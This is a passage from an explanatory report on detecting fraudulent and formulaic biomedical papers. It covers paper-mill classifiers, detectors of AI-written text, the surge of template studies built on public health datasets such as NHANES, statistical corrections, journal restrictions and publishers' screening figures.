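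### What happens when the controls come from the same journals

*Predicting retracted research* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2025) compared retracted papers with papers from the same journals and years, using 9,028 articles from 2000 to 2020, half of them retracted. It tested more than a dozen models, which were given each paper's title, abstract, topic, first author, country, year and number of citations. The best model was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the abstract hurt performance less than removing any other feature, although the differences were small. Two commercial chatbots were useless because they answered that none of the papers had been retracted.

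Fletcher and Stevenson's accuracy was lower partly because their task was harder. They included retractions for all reasons, and an abstract is unlikely to reveal that a laboratory mislabelled a sample. Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, looked only at fraud, such as invented data or manipulated images. He matched 800 fraudulent papers with 800 others by journal and year, and nearly always by topic, then analysed their full texts.

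Markowitz expected fraudulent authors to write in a way that is harder to check, with more jargon and fewer concrete details. Fraudulent papers did score higher on a combined measure of such features, but the difference was small. A randomly chosen fraudulent paper would outscore a randomly chosen control about 58% of the time. The fraudulent papers were also easier to read, the opposite of what he had predicted. A model using more than 100 language features had a sensitivity of 75.1% and a specificity of 68.0%. If 3% of papers were fraudulent, only about 7% of the papers it flagged would be fraudulent. A model based on individual words and pairs of words did slightly better, with an accuracy of 75.6%.

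These results suggest that the choice of controls explains some of the cancer classifier's 91% accuracy. They can't show how much, because mill papers made from templates should be easier to recognise than fraud by individual researchers, who each write in their own way.

Matched controls from a compromised journal tend to make a classifier look worse than it is, whereas elite controls tend to make it look better. A journal that published many mill papers probably still contains some that nobody has found, and the test counts these as genuine. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 87% and a true specificity of 96%, but 10% of the supposedly genuine papers came from mills. The classifier would correctly flag most of those mill papers, but the test would count each one as a false positive, so the measured specificity would be only about 88%.

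### Why the number of flagged papers stopped rising

The share of cancer papers flagged rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, the share passed 10% in 2022. The yearly number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest it may have fallen because publishers had begun to stop mill papers, mills had adopted new templates after AI writing tools arrived, or PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

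Delays at PubMed are probably the least important. The researchers downloaded the database in March 2025, when most papers from 2023 should already have been in it. Any delay would also leave out unflagged papers, so the flagged share should hardly change unless mill papers take longer to appear.

Publishers certainly stopped some papers. Hindawi suspended its special issues for three months from mid-October 2022, and its papers were the largest group of retracted papers in the classifier's training data. But mills could send similar manuscripts elsewhere, where the classifier should still recognise them. The advertisements also give no sign that the trade collapsed. The Russian business in the *BuyTheBy* collection offered far more topics in 2026 than in 2024.

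New templates would make the classifier less sensitive even if fraud did not fall. Its sensitivity already varied by year in the test. Papers from 2014 made up 3% of the test papers but 12% of the missed mill papers, which implies that the classifier missed at least about a quarter of that year's mill papers, compared with 13% overall. Mills changed their templates even before they had chatbots, and a language model makes this much easier because it can word the abstract of every paper differently.

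AI writing could reduce false alarms too. If the classifier responds to the English of second-language authors, an honest researcher who has a chatbot polish an abstract is less likely to be flagged. The number of flags could therefore fall even if mills changed nothing. Separating these effects would require measuring the classifier's sensitivity on confirmed mill papers from 2023 and 2024 alone, and its specificity on genuine papers from the same years. Few papers that recent had been retracted when the researchers built their training set, so the classifier had the least training on those years.

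### Detectors of AI-written text

Another kind of classifier estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Early versions mostly measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text's words are to a language model. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity because language models tend to choose likely words. But people writing in a second language also tend to use common words and simple constructions, so their writing can have low perplexity too. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays machine-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

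Newer detectors learn from pairs of texts. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) train a detector to tell human texts from counterparts that a language model wrote on the same subjects. They then find human texts that it wrongly flags, generate counterparts for those, and train it again. On a benchmark that included scientific papers, leading commercial competitors had error rates more than 38 times as high. They also found no bias against second-language writers. Pairing avoids the problem with the cancer study's controls because both texts in a pair have the same topic and a similar form.

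False alarms are also much easier to measure for this kind of detector. Almost any paper from before 2020 is certain to have a human author, so researchers can test a detector on thousands of ordinary papers from any country or journal. They have no similar supply of papers known to be genuine for testing a paper-mill classifier. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on which model wrote the text and how much a person changed it afterwards, and a detector may do worse on models released after it was trained.

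The boundary between human and machine writing is also unclear. A researcher may write a draft and have a chatbot correct the grammar, or supply notes and have it write every sentence. A yes-or-no detector has to label each of these papers as either human or machine-written.

Estimates for a whole literature avoid judging individual papers. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15 million PubMed abstracts. Some words that chatbots favour, such as "delves", suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT's release. The researchers used earlier years to predict how many abstracts would contain such words and compared the prediction with the actual number:

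Minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts = observed share with marker words − expected share with marker words

If 25% of abstracts contain at least one word from a list, and only 10% normally would, then something changed at least 15% of them. The true share of AI-assisted abstracts is higher, because many contain no word from the list. Kobak and colleagues applied this method to abstracts from 2024 and estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of them.

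Other methods give similar or higher figures for the same year. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share at up to 22% in computer science and up to 9% in mathematics. The American Association for Cancer Research ran the Pangram detector on submissions to ten of its journals and reported in 2025 that 23% of the previous year's abstracts probably contained machine-written text. The current share is almost certainly higher, since many more researchers now use language models.

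These figures are many times larger than any plausible change in fraud between 2022 and 2024, so most authors who used AI must have used it for honest work. Even a perfect detector of AI text would therefore be bad at identifying fabricated papers. Suppose that 3% of papers are fabricated, and that AI wrote 60% of the fabricated papers and 25% of the honest ones. Only about 7% of the papers the detector flagged would be fabricated. If honest authors used AI as often as dishonest ones, that figure would fall to 3%, the same as among all papers.

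Treating AI text as suspicious would also do the most harm to researchers who write in a second language, since they have the most to gain from a chatbot's help. A detector can still show that an author broke a journal's rule on disclosing AI use. It can also help when the text is supposed to be a person's own judgement, as in a peer review. It is no help when everyone knows that a machine wrote the paper and the only question is whether the results are right.

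### Learning only from fraud already caught

All the fraud classifiers described here learn from papers already exposed as fraudulent. Fletcher and Stevenson warn that models trained on past cases struggle with new forms of misconduct. The detectors of invented tables and generated figures, for example, lost most of their sensitivity when a new generator appeared. Barnett's university says his team will improve its text classifier as more mill activity is confirmed (QUT, 2026). But publishers often take one to three years to retract a paper, so a template that mills adopted this year might not enter the training data until 2028.

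The exposed papers are also an unrepresentative sample of what paper mills produce. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions* (2026) counts 246 retractions for paper mill activity in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023, the year of Hindawi's mass retractions. A classifier trained on such data learns far more about the journals that one publisher cleaned up than about mills that published in journals that nobody checked.

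The same problem affects tools that use citations instead of wording. The Problematic Paper Screener's "Feet of Clay" detector lists articles that cite retracted work. According to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions*, an earlier study found that 1.43% of 775,000 articles citing retracted papers had themselves been retracted, 12 times the general rate. The share rose from 0.98% for articles with one retracted reference to 9.58% for those with five. But papers in the same special issue often cite one another, and a publisher investigating that issue may retract them together, so the citation may show only that both papers were in a journal under investigation.

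Using a classifier can strengthen this bias. If editors mainly investigate the papers it flags, most of the fraud they confirm will be of a kind it already detects. Training on those papers makes the classifier better at finding similar ones. Other kinds of fraud stay out of both the training data and the tests, so the classifier's measured sensitivity can rise even while it catches a smaller share of all fraud.

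Investigators could avoid this by choosing 400 flagged Chinese cancer papers at random and checking their underlying records. If the records settled every case, they could estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. Carlisle needed three hours per paper for trials with patient records, and at that rate the audit would take about 1,200 hours. Estimating the share of mill papers that the classifier misses would take more work. If 10% of papers came from mills and the classifier performed as in its first test, only about six of 400 unflagged papers would be mill papers, too few for a precise estimate. Some authors would also refuse to share their records or no longer have them, and investigators could not count those papers as fraudulent for that reason alone.

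## Mass-produced papers from public health datasets

Checking the underlying records can expose invented patients, but it helps little with a paper that analyses real people from a public database. Journals have published thousands of such papers since 2022. Many are formulaic, with authors filling in a fixed template by testing one variable against one disease. Even if the calculations are correct, the result can be a coincidence or have an obvious explanation that the authors ignored.

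Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital, studies papers that mine a US database of suspected drug side effects. He says in Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) that these papers are very difficult to retract for fraud "because there is no fraud". He calls them useless but probably not fake.

### One survey and 245,000 pairs of variables

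The best-studied source of formulaic papers is the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). It is designed to recruit about 10,000 new people every two years for interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. The 2021–2023 survey has more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data and use free software packages to extract and analyse them.

Seven hundred variables make about 245,000 pairs. Researchers usually call a link between two variables statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would pass this test. Many NHANES variables really are related, but anyone who tests enough pairs will eventually find something to publish.

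In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers, in 147 journals, that linked a single factor to a health condition using NHANES data. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The primary author was based in China for 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020, and for 292 of the 316 after that. One research group submitted two papers on the same body shape index at the same time, one about calcium deposits in the aorta and the other about cognitive impairment, and two different journals accepted them.

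ChatGPT could not have started the growth, because researchers must have written nearly all of the 33 papers from 2022 before its release that November. Ready-made software for NHANES is a more likely cause of the first jump, although chatbots may well have contributed to the larger jumps that followed.

### What correction does to 28 findings on depression

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. Each paper linked it to a factor such as vitamin C, blood cadmium or poor dental health, and none accounted for the other links that people were testing in the same survey. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one set and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. This method is designed to keep the expected share of false findings among accepted findings below 5%, even if the tests are related, as tests on the same survey often are.

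To apply it, they ranked the p-values from the smallest (1) to the largest (28) and calculated:

Corrected p = p × (28 / rank) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28)

The sum in the last bracket is about 3.93. If a larger p-value ends up with a smaller corrected value than one ranked before it, both get the smaller value. Four of the results show how this works:

| Factor linked to depression | Reported p | Rank | Corrected p | Still below 0.05? |
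|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.002 | 13 | 0.017 | Yes |
| Muscle mass | 0.008 | 15 (tied) | 0.059 | No |
| Non-HDL cholesterol | 0.023 | 19 | 0.133 | No |
| Blood pressure | 0.044 | 28 | 0.173 | No |

Blood pressure has the largest p-value, so 28/rank is 1 and its corrected p-value is 0.044 × 3.93 = 0.173. Of the 28 links, 13 remained significant. Two papers had studied physical activity, and the link remained significant in only one of them.

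This result does not sort the 28 findings into 13 true and 15 false, because it depends heavily on the factor of 3.93. A more common method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, leaves that factor out and assumes that the tests are independent or related in a favourable way. It would accept all 28 results, because even the largest p-value is below 0.05. It would accept any set of results that were all significant to begin with, so it is no use when people publish only significant results.

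The number 28 is also too low, because it counts only published links and leaves out tests that researchers ran and abandoned. Suchak and colleagues say they could not determine the true number. If researchers had tried 700 variables and found no link between depression and the other 672, the corrected p-value for inflammatory bowel disease would rise from 0.017 to about 0.77. The example shows that a p-value of 0.03 or 0.04 means very little when many people are searching the same data.

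Correcting for chance doesn't deal with confounding, where a third factor explains the link between two others. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vitamin D and depression. One NHANES study accounted for diet quality and access to food and found that the link disappeared. Three simpler papers reported the link and have received 30 citations, compared with 2 for the better study. A reader who judges the evidence by the number of papers or citations would reach the wrong conclusion.

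### Unexplained survey years and repeated papers

Some authors used only part of the available data. Suchak and colleagues looked at 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a score calculated from blood cell counts, and found that ten left out some of the available NHANES years. Two of the papers linked the index to diabetes. One used data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although diabetes data were available for 1999–2020.

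Authors who choose which survey years to analyze have more chances to find a significant result. The ten surveys from 1999 to 2018 alone can form 55 unbroken runs. These overlap, so they are not 55 independent tests, but a weak association may be significant in some runs and not in others. Readers cannot tell from a finished paper whether its authors tried other years first. Authors may also have an innocent reason for leaving out years, such as a missing variable that they needed for their adjustments, but then they should say so.

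Other authors published the same analysis more than once or repeated somebody else's. Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that shared their exposure, outcome and population with at least one other paper. These papers covered only 156 different questions, so 255 were repeats. Journals published six papers within a year on the link between chronic kidney disease and a score for diet and lifestyle. The 411 papers included 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024. In 29 cases, *Frontiers in Nutrition* published a paper on a question it had already covered.

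These six papers use the same survey, so they don't independently confirm one another. If the survey's sample contained a chance link, it would appear in all six. A later review that counted them as six independent studies would greatly overstate the evidence.

Plagiarism software is unlikely to catch the repeats. Maupin and colleagues had language models rewrite three published papers and ran the results through a leading plagiarism checker. No single source accounted for more than 5% of the text, which Springer Nature generally doesn't consider a sign of plagiarism. Three papers are too few to estimate how often the checker would fail, and an attentive editor might still have rejected the rewrites.

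### Nine datasets with more papers than forecast

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for similar growth across 36 health and biomedical datasets. They used the OpenAlex database to count the papers that mentioned each dataset in the title or abstract. From the counts for 2014–2022 they forecast those for 2023–2025, using a standard method called ARIMA. In the version they chose, the forecast works roughly like this:

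Change this year = *a* × last year's change + *b* × last year's forecast error + new error

Software fits *a* and *b* to the earlier counts and calculates a range that should contain the actual count 95% of the time if the old pattern continues. Nine datasets had a 2025 count above this range.

| Dataset | Contents | Access | Papers in 2025 compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US public health data, including deaths | Open | 17.4 times |
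| TriNetX | Hospital patient records | Institutional licence | 8.0 times |
| FAERS | Reports of suspected drug side effects | Open | 5.6 times |
| FinnGen | Genetic and health data from Finland | Summaries open, the rest on application | 5.5 times |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of disease and death by country | Open | 3.2 times |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | On application | 2.9 times |
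| NHANES | US health survey | Open | 2.4 times |
| UK Biobank | Genetic and health data from Britain | Summaries open, the rest on application | 2.3 times |
| MIMIC | Intensive care records | Approved users | 2.3 times |

Together the nine had 23,005 papers in 2025, up from 7,655 in 2022. The forecast was about 11,400, so the excess was 11,577, or half of the year's papers. The 95% ranges are rough because the model was fitted to only nine annual counts. But the excess is so large that a somewhat different forecast would still leave thousands of papers unexplained.

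Spick and colleagues also counted papers that mentioned "genomics", a mature field that adopted much stricter statistical thresholds after its own flood of unreliable findings. If OpenAlex had begun to cover more journals, or AI had made all researchers more productive, genomics papers should have increased too, but they grew only by a factor of 1.4. At that rate, there would have been about 10,700 papers using the nine datasets in 2025, close to the ARIMA forecast.

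The control cannot rule out causes specific to one dataset. UK Biobank, for example, released new data during the period, which would attract honest researchers. The excess of 11,577 papers is therefore not a count of bad papers, because some of them are probably good and some formulaic papers probably fall within the forecast.

Titles provide further evidence of templates. The share of CDC WONDER papers with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. In genomics titles, no word's share changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. The share of NHANES papers with "NHANES" in the title rose from 22% to 43%. Suchak and colleagues searched only for papers with that word in the title, so part of the rise they found may reflect a change in how papers were titled. But Maupin and colleagues, who also searched abstracts, found that NHANES papers of all kinds doubled between 2022 and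 2024.

Papers from China accounted for the largest share of the growth, with 8,679 more in 2025 than in 2022. But most of the increase in TriNetX papers came from the United States, and the largest share of the increase in CDC WONDER papers came from Pakistan.

### Mills, shared software or individuals with chatbots

Spick and colleagues think that paper mills may well be responsible for the rise in papers, but they acknowledge that individuals using language models could produce the same trend without coordination, so the number of papers alone cannot show who wrote them or how. The timing suggests that AI was not the only cause. Chatbots became available to users of every dataset at the same time, but the numbers of papers using NHANES, FinnGen and the Global Burden of Disease study departed from their earlier trends in 2023, the number using FAERS did so in 2024, and the largest jumps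 for TriNetX and CDC WONDER came in 2025. People may have been sharing instructions for one dataset after another, and AI may have made those instructions quicker to follow.

Degen and colleagues investigated this possibility in *Paper mill or paper mine?*. They had published a statistical method for projecting disease rates, and noticed a surge in citations to it from papers that used the Global Burden of Disease database and had authors in China. They read 713 papers based on the database to see which software versions the authors reported, whether they shared code and whether they disclosed using AI. They also compared the figures in 180 papers.

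The researchers concluded that no single mill was behind the growth. Many of the papers appeared to come from independent authors who used the same resources. Degen identified one likely source, a company in Guangzhou that sells tutorials and software, including AI writing tools, for producing papers from particular public databases. But more than 99% of the authors had not shared their code, so the researchers could not establish who had used the company's products. They describe its software as only one possibility.

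Unlike a paper mill's customer, someone who takes such a company's tutorial, runs the analysis and writes the paper is its real author, however dull the paper is. Similar figures are therefore weak evidence that anyone bought a place in the author list. Free tools could also produce such figures. *Open-Source R Shiny Dashboard (Global Burden of Disease Analysis Suite)* (Hamed, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard with open code that runs standard analyses of this database.

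The papers based on CDC WONDER data are harder to explain innocently. In *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues counted 88 such papers in 2021 and 1,223 in 2025, while the average number of authors per paper rose from two to eight. They read a random sample of 40 and found that all of them used the same statistical method and software, divided the population in the same way and had almost identical limitations sections, although their author lists were completely different.

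Using the same free software is not suspicious in itself, but unrelated teams are much less likely to write the same limitations section independently. It is also unclear why a simple analysis of public data should need eight people, or 31 in one case. Maupin and colleagues suggest that junior doctors want publications for visa applications and hospital training posts, and may take courses that end with a paper made from a template. The researchers cannot tell how many people paid to be listed as authors, and some papers may be genuine international collaborations.

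### How journals have restricted these papers

In July 2024 the publisher Frontiers began to reject Mendelian randomisation studies based on public data unless the authors confirmed the result with new experiments or with data from their own institution. Mendelian randomisation uses inherited genetic differences to test whether a trait causes a disease, and researchers can run a simple version from public summary data. According to *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), the publisher's own account, submissions of these studies fell by 61% in the first month and by more than 70% by September 2025. Frontiers had rejected 5,513 of the studies by then. It extended the rule to NHANES and similar datasets in May 2025 and rejected 1,382 NHANES papers in about four months.

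PLOS says it now holds studies of public health databases to common standards on the research question and the age of the data. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, quote the editor of *PLOS ONE* as saying that the rejection rate for these studies rose from 40% to 94%.

In 2024, *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 studies of FAERS, the US side-effect database, which made up nearly 60% of its papers that year. These studies test whether reports about one drug mention a side effect more often than reports about other drugs do. The comparison cannot measure risk, because nobody knows how many people took the drug without filing a report. One paper linked sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension, a disease doctors prescribe it to treat. In July 2025, the journal stopped considering such studies unless it had invited them, Retraction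 Watch reported.

These figures show that fewer such papers get into the journals with restrictions, but not that authors write fewer of them, because a rejected author can try another journal or dataset. Maupin and colleagues suggest that the restrictions on NHANES may have pushed mills towards CDC WONDER, where papers surged in 2025. The authors' countries don't fit that explanation very well, since the NHANES papers came mostly from China and the growth in CDC WONDER papers came from Pakistan, India and the United States. A mill could have changed its dataset and its customers at the same time, but it is at least as likely that different people discovered the same trick.

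NHANES papers of this type are also still appearing. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of recent biomedical studies for testing AI agents, includes several from July to September 2026, one of which links a measure of body fat to calcium deposits in the aorta. Measuring the effect of the restrictions properly would require counting papers in all journals before and after the rules changed, and comparing restricted datasets with unrestricted ones.

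Requiring a second dataset would filter out most chance findings. A link that arose by chance in NHANES has only about a 2.5% probability of being significant in the same direction in independent data. But results caused by confounding would often pass the check. People with poor diets may have both low vitamin D and more depression in another country too, so the second dataset could reproduce the misleading link between vitamin D and depression.

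Asking for an institution's own data also creates a new opportunity for fraud. Anyone can rerun an NHANES analysis, but outsiders usually cannot inspect a hospital's private spreadsheet, and Carlisle's work at *Anaesthesia* showed that such spreadsheets can contain invented patients. An author who needs 200 local patients to get past an editor could make them up. Journals should therefore ask to see the additional records, or they may still receive worthless papers, now based on false data instead of real data.

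### The case for friction, and its cost to honest researchers

*More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) argues that journals should make this kind of publishing slower and more difficult. When a manuscript takes little time to produce, peer review becomes the main limit on how many papers an author can publish. Reviewers are already scarce, and each formulaic submission takes their time away from better papers. Byrne and Stender want editors to reject such papers before review, using standard letters to save work. Their requirements for authors include registering the study plan in advance, using the full dataset unless there is a reason not to, and correcting for multiple tests.

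They warn that authors and mills can adapt to new requirements, especially if nobody enforces them. Language models make this easier because they can fill in a checklist or write a plausible reason for leaving out six years of data. Advance registration is harder to get around, but only if the author has not already seen the results. With a public dataset, an author can run the analysis before registering the plan.

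Data providers could prevent this by releasing data only after approving a plan. UK Biobank already publishes the aims of each approved project and expects authors to cite its number. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, checked 321 UK Biobank papers on topics common in formulaic papers. They found no valid project number for 7% and a substantial departure from the stated aims in 25%. The share with such departures rose from 12% in 2021 to 28% in 2025. UK Biobank may have approved some of the changes without publishing them. Even so, it can compare a paper with its plan, which is impossible for NHANES.

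Spick and colleagues favour controlled access for some datasets because they think open data invites abuse. Their figures only partly support this. Researchers must apply for CHARLS, show credentials for MIMIC and have a licence for TriNetX, but the number of papers using these three still grew between 2.3 and 8 times. The number using GTEx, a genetic dataset that anyone can download, stayed about the same. Ease of access may matter less than how easily one standard analysis can be repeated for hundreds of diseases.

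Controlled access can also make a paper harder to check. TriNetX users build patient groups and run a limited set of analyses through a point-and-click dashboard, and neither they nor sleuths can look through the records for errors. According to *Is “Full Access to All the Data” Necessary?* (2026), up to 100 articles in the JAMA family of journals that used TriNetX include a false statement that an author had full access to the data.

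In *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, Lumbard and Routledge (2025) defend openness because shared data let other people find inconsistencies and implausible patterns. Both are editors at *PLOS Medicine*, which has required authors to share their data since 2014. Their argument is strongest against fabrication and less convincing against a formulaic NHANES paper, whose data are already public and contain nothing false. A critic can rerun the analysis in such a paper, but first has to think it is worth the effort.

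Ide and Nakayama worry more about honest researchers. They consider a 94% rejection rate high, and note that a dataset may be popular because it is good. They also say that editors can't easily distinguish bad intentions from inexperience, so harsh rules may discourage people who are still learning. Such rules will mainly hurt researchers without money to collect their own data, who benefit most from a free survey and are least able to add a second dataset. Scientists raised a similar objection to a separate US National Institutes of Health proposal to tighten access to human data. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human data access policy*, they say it would disproportionately affect early-career researchers and poorer institutions.

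In a comment on Retraction Watch's article, Wei Liu of Zhengzhou University, whose team has published seven FAERS papers since 2021, argued for stricter review instead of a ban. Useful work can come from this database. For example, an analysis of side-effect reports suggested that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might increase the risk of bladder cancer. Later studies supported the link, and regulators changed the drug's label. Khouri, a critic of the mass-produced papers, estimates that 60% to 70% of changes to drug labels after approval come from databases like this one.

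Rumi Chunara of New York University, who sometimes works with public data, calls the publishers' policies reasonable in NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*. Chunara says checklists take a lot of time but lead to good work. NCHS (2026), the US agency responsible for NHANES, has noted the concern about low-quality papers but will keep the data public. It leaves responsibility for the quality of analyses to the people who run them and the institutions that publish them.

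Nobody knows how many good papers the restrictions block. An editor could estimate the number by sending a random sample of rejected manuscripts to specialists who don't know the journal's decision. If more than 6 in every 100 submissions to *PLOS ONE* meet its own standards for publication, the journal must be rejecting some of them at its present rejection rate.

### A paper without a template in under 26 minutes

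In January 2026 OpenAI released Prism, a free online workspace for writing scientific papers. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* says that the language model GPT-5.2 works inside the project and can access the text, equations and references. Spick tried it and in under 26 minutes had a decent paper that didn't follow any of the usual templates. In 2025, Spick and Maupin's team needed about two hours for each paper they rewrote with chatbots, partly because they had to correct the errors. At 26 minutes each, one person could produce 18 papers in an eight-hour day.

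One trial does not show how often Prism would do as well, and AI systems that carry out whole studies still make serious mistakes. But the trial does show that mass production no longer requires a template. Authors used templates because writing each paper separately took too long. If a model can give every paper its own title, structure and figures, editors can't rely on stock titles or copied limitations sections to recognise mass-produced papers. Honest authors who follow a standard format might then be flagged more often than people who mass-produce papers.

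Counts of papers per dataset would still reveal a surge in papers, because they don't depend on wording, but they can't identify which papers are worthless. Editors could also compare papers by exposure and outcome, which rewording doesn't change. Maupin and colleagues found repeats this way. This method would catch the seventh paper on the same kidney question but not the first paper on a new and equally arbitrary pair of variables.

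When a paper links a new pair of variables, a reviewer could use the public data to repeat the analysis with every survey year, adjust for obvious confounders and count how many unrelated variables give an equally strong result. Software could do much of this work. These checks can show that a result is fragile, but a result that passes them may still not interest anyone.

More radically, Spick and colleagues suggest that journals could decline to publish a link between two variables if anyone can calculate it from an open dataset within minutes. Journals would treat the answer as already available, and editors would not need to know whether a mill, a student or a chatbot had written the manuscript. But the rule would need an exception for early warnings like the one about pioglitazone, and editors would have to recognise them among hundreds of false alarms.

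## What publishers' screening catches, and the move towards proof of authenticity

Restrictions on studies of public datasets cover one kind of paper. For everything else, publishers depend on general screening, in which software checks each manuscript and staff investigate what it flags. Publishers have released figures on how many manuscripts they stop this way, but not on how many fraudulent ones get through. Some people who run the screening doubt that it can keep up with AI and want authors to prove that their work is authentic.

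### Four stages of screening

Publishers used to investigate mainly when somebody complained. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 specialists at 13 organisations, describes a newer routine with four stages:

1. At submission, software examines email addresses, author identifiers, references, text and images. It also looks for signs that separate manuscripts are connected.
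2. During peer review, publishers monitor the quality of the reviews and look for patterns that suggest manipulation.
3. Once an editor has decided to accept a paper, but before the authors hear about it, staff check that the reviews had substance and look at what changed during revision.
4. After publication, staff follow up concerns from readers, universities and sleuths. Some publishers receive an alert when someone comments on one of their papers on PubPeer.

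The later checks are useful because some evidence doesn't exist when a manuscript is submitted. Authors can add names or citations during revision, and the copied reviews that exposed the fraud at Hindawi were written after submission.

Some large publishers employ more than 100 people for this work. One publisher told STM that its new tool had screened over two million submissions in eight or nine months. People still make the decisions. A clear case of plagiarism may take weeks to resolve, and a dispute involving several authors and a university can last for years. STM acknowledges that false positives remain a problem, because a tool that flags too many papers gives staff more cases than they can handle.

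### How the STM Integrity Hub works

Many small publishers can't afford a system like this, and even a large publisher sees only its own submissions. In 2022 STM launched the Integrity Hub, a shared screening service that publishers connect to their manuscript-handling software. According to STM's *Integrity Hub*, publishers choose which outside tools to switch on and pay based on how many manuscripts they receive. Some tools come from companies such as Clear Skies. Elsevier and Springer Nature donated others they had developed for their own journals.

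The Hub can also compare manuscripts across publishers. If a paper mill sends one manuscript to several journals, each editor sees what looks like an ordinary submission. In *GenAI*, Joris van Rossum, who directs the Hub, lists a tool that checks for such duplicates. The tool becomes more useful with every publisher that joins, because it can find a duplicate only if both journals take part.

Each publisher decides what to do with the Hub's results, including whether to reject a paper. STM stresses that information sharing through the Hub has to comply with competition law.

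### What "about 1,000 a month" could mean

STM has published two sets of figures for the Hub, nine months apart. The percentages in the table follow from the first two rows.

| | STM (2025), September | STM (2026), June |
|---|---|---|
| Papers screened each month | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Submissions intercepted each month as suspected mill papers | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share intercepted | 0.8% | 0.5% |
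| Publishers using the Hub in their workflow | More than 35 | More than 50 |
| Tools | 15 | 20 |

If the Hub had kept intercepting 0.8% of papers, the June figure would have been 1,600. The drop could mean screening has become less effective. Mills may be submitting more fluent manuscripts with fewer traces, and the additional tools may not make up for this.

But the new members could also explain it. Suppose the original publishers still account for 125,000 papers and 1,000 interceptions, and the other 75,000 papers come from journals that paper mills seldom target. If 0.3% of those were intercepted, the total would be 1,225, which STM might still describe as about 1,000.

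Rounding alone could even hide a constant rate. At 0.6% of papers throughout, the Hub's totals would be 750 and 1,200, and STM would report both as 1,000 if it rounds to the nearest thousand.

The figure for interceptions may also be out of date. The June 2026 document still gives September 2025 as the date of its data, although the number of papers screened has changed. STM may have forgotten to change the date, or it may have updated the figures for papers and publishers but not the one for interceptions.

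Finally, mills may have started to avoid journals that use the Hub. A lower rate would then be a sign of success for those journals, but not for the ones that received the papers instead.

The published data can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require exact monthly counts for the same group of publishers, and regular tests of the tools on a fixed set of confirmed mill manuscripts. STM would also have to define "intercepted", because a publisher might count every manuscript it rejected after a flag, or only those where an investigation found fraud.

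### Why Wiley's figures are so much higher

Wiley tested its own screening service in 2024 on more than 270 journals. The service combined six checks, including checks for similarity to known mill papers, tortured phrases, unusual publication records and signs of AI misuse. The Publication Plan's *The paper mill problem* reports that the service flagged 10–13% of submissions, at least 12 times the share the Hub intercepts.

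Most of that gap probably comes from counting different things. Wiley's percentage covers every flagged manuscript, each of which an editor still had to consider. The journals rejected 600 to 1,000 manuscripts a month after they began using the service. Even that is nearly as many as the Hub reports for more than 35 publishers, so the Hub's figure may cover only part of what its members stop. But journals reject many manuscripts for ordinary reasons, so some of Wiley's rejections might have happened without the service.

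COPE and STM have estimated that about 2% of submissions are suspect. At that rate, 4,000 of the papers that went through the Hub in June 2026 would have been suspect, and 1,000 interceptions would be at most a quarter of them. If the true share were 0.5%, the same 1,000 could be nearly all the suspect papers. We therefore can't tell from the number of interceptions whether the screening is poor or excellent.

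No publisher reports how much it misses. STM's report describes the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity without giving a value for either. IEEE could partly estimate how much it misses by running its current tools on the conference papers that Abalkina and colleagues matched to advertisements and counting how many the tools flag. The result would apply only to mills that advertise, but it would be more informative than another count of intercepted papers.

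### More submissions for the same people to check

Every flag takes someone's time, and the number of submissions is growing much faster than the number of people available to check them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

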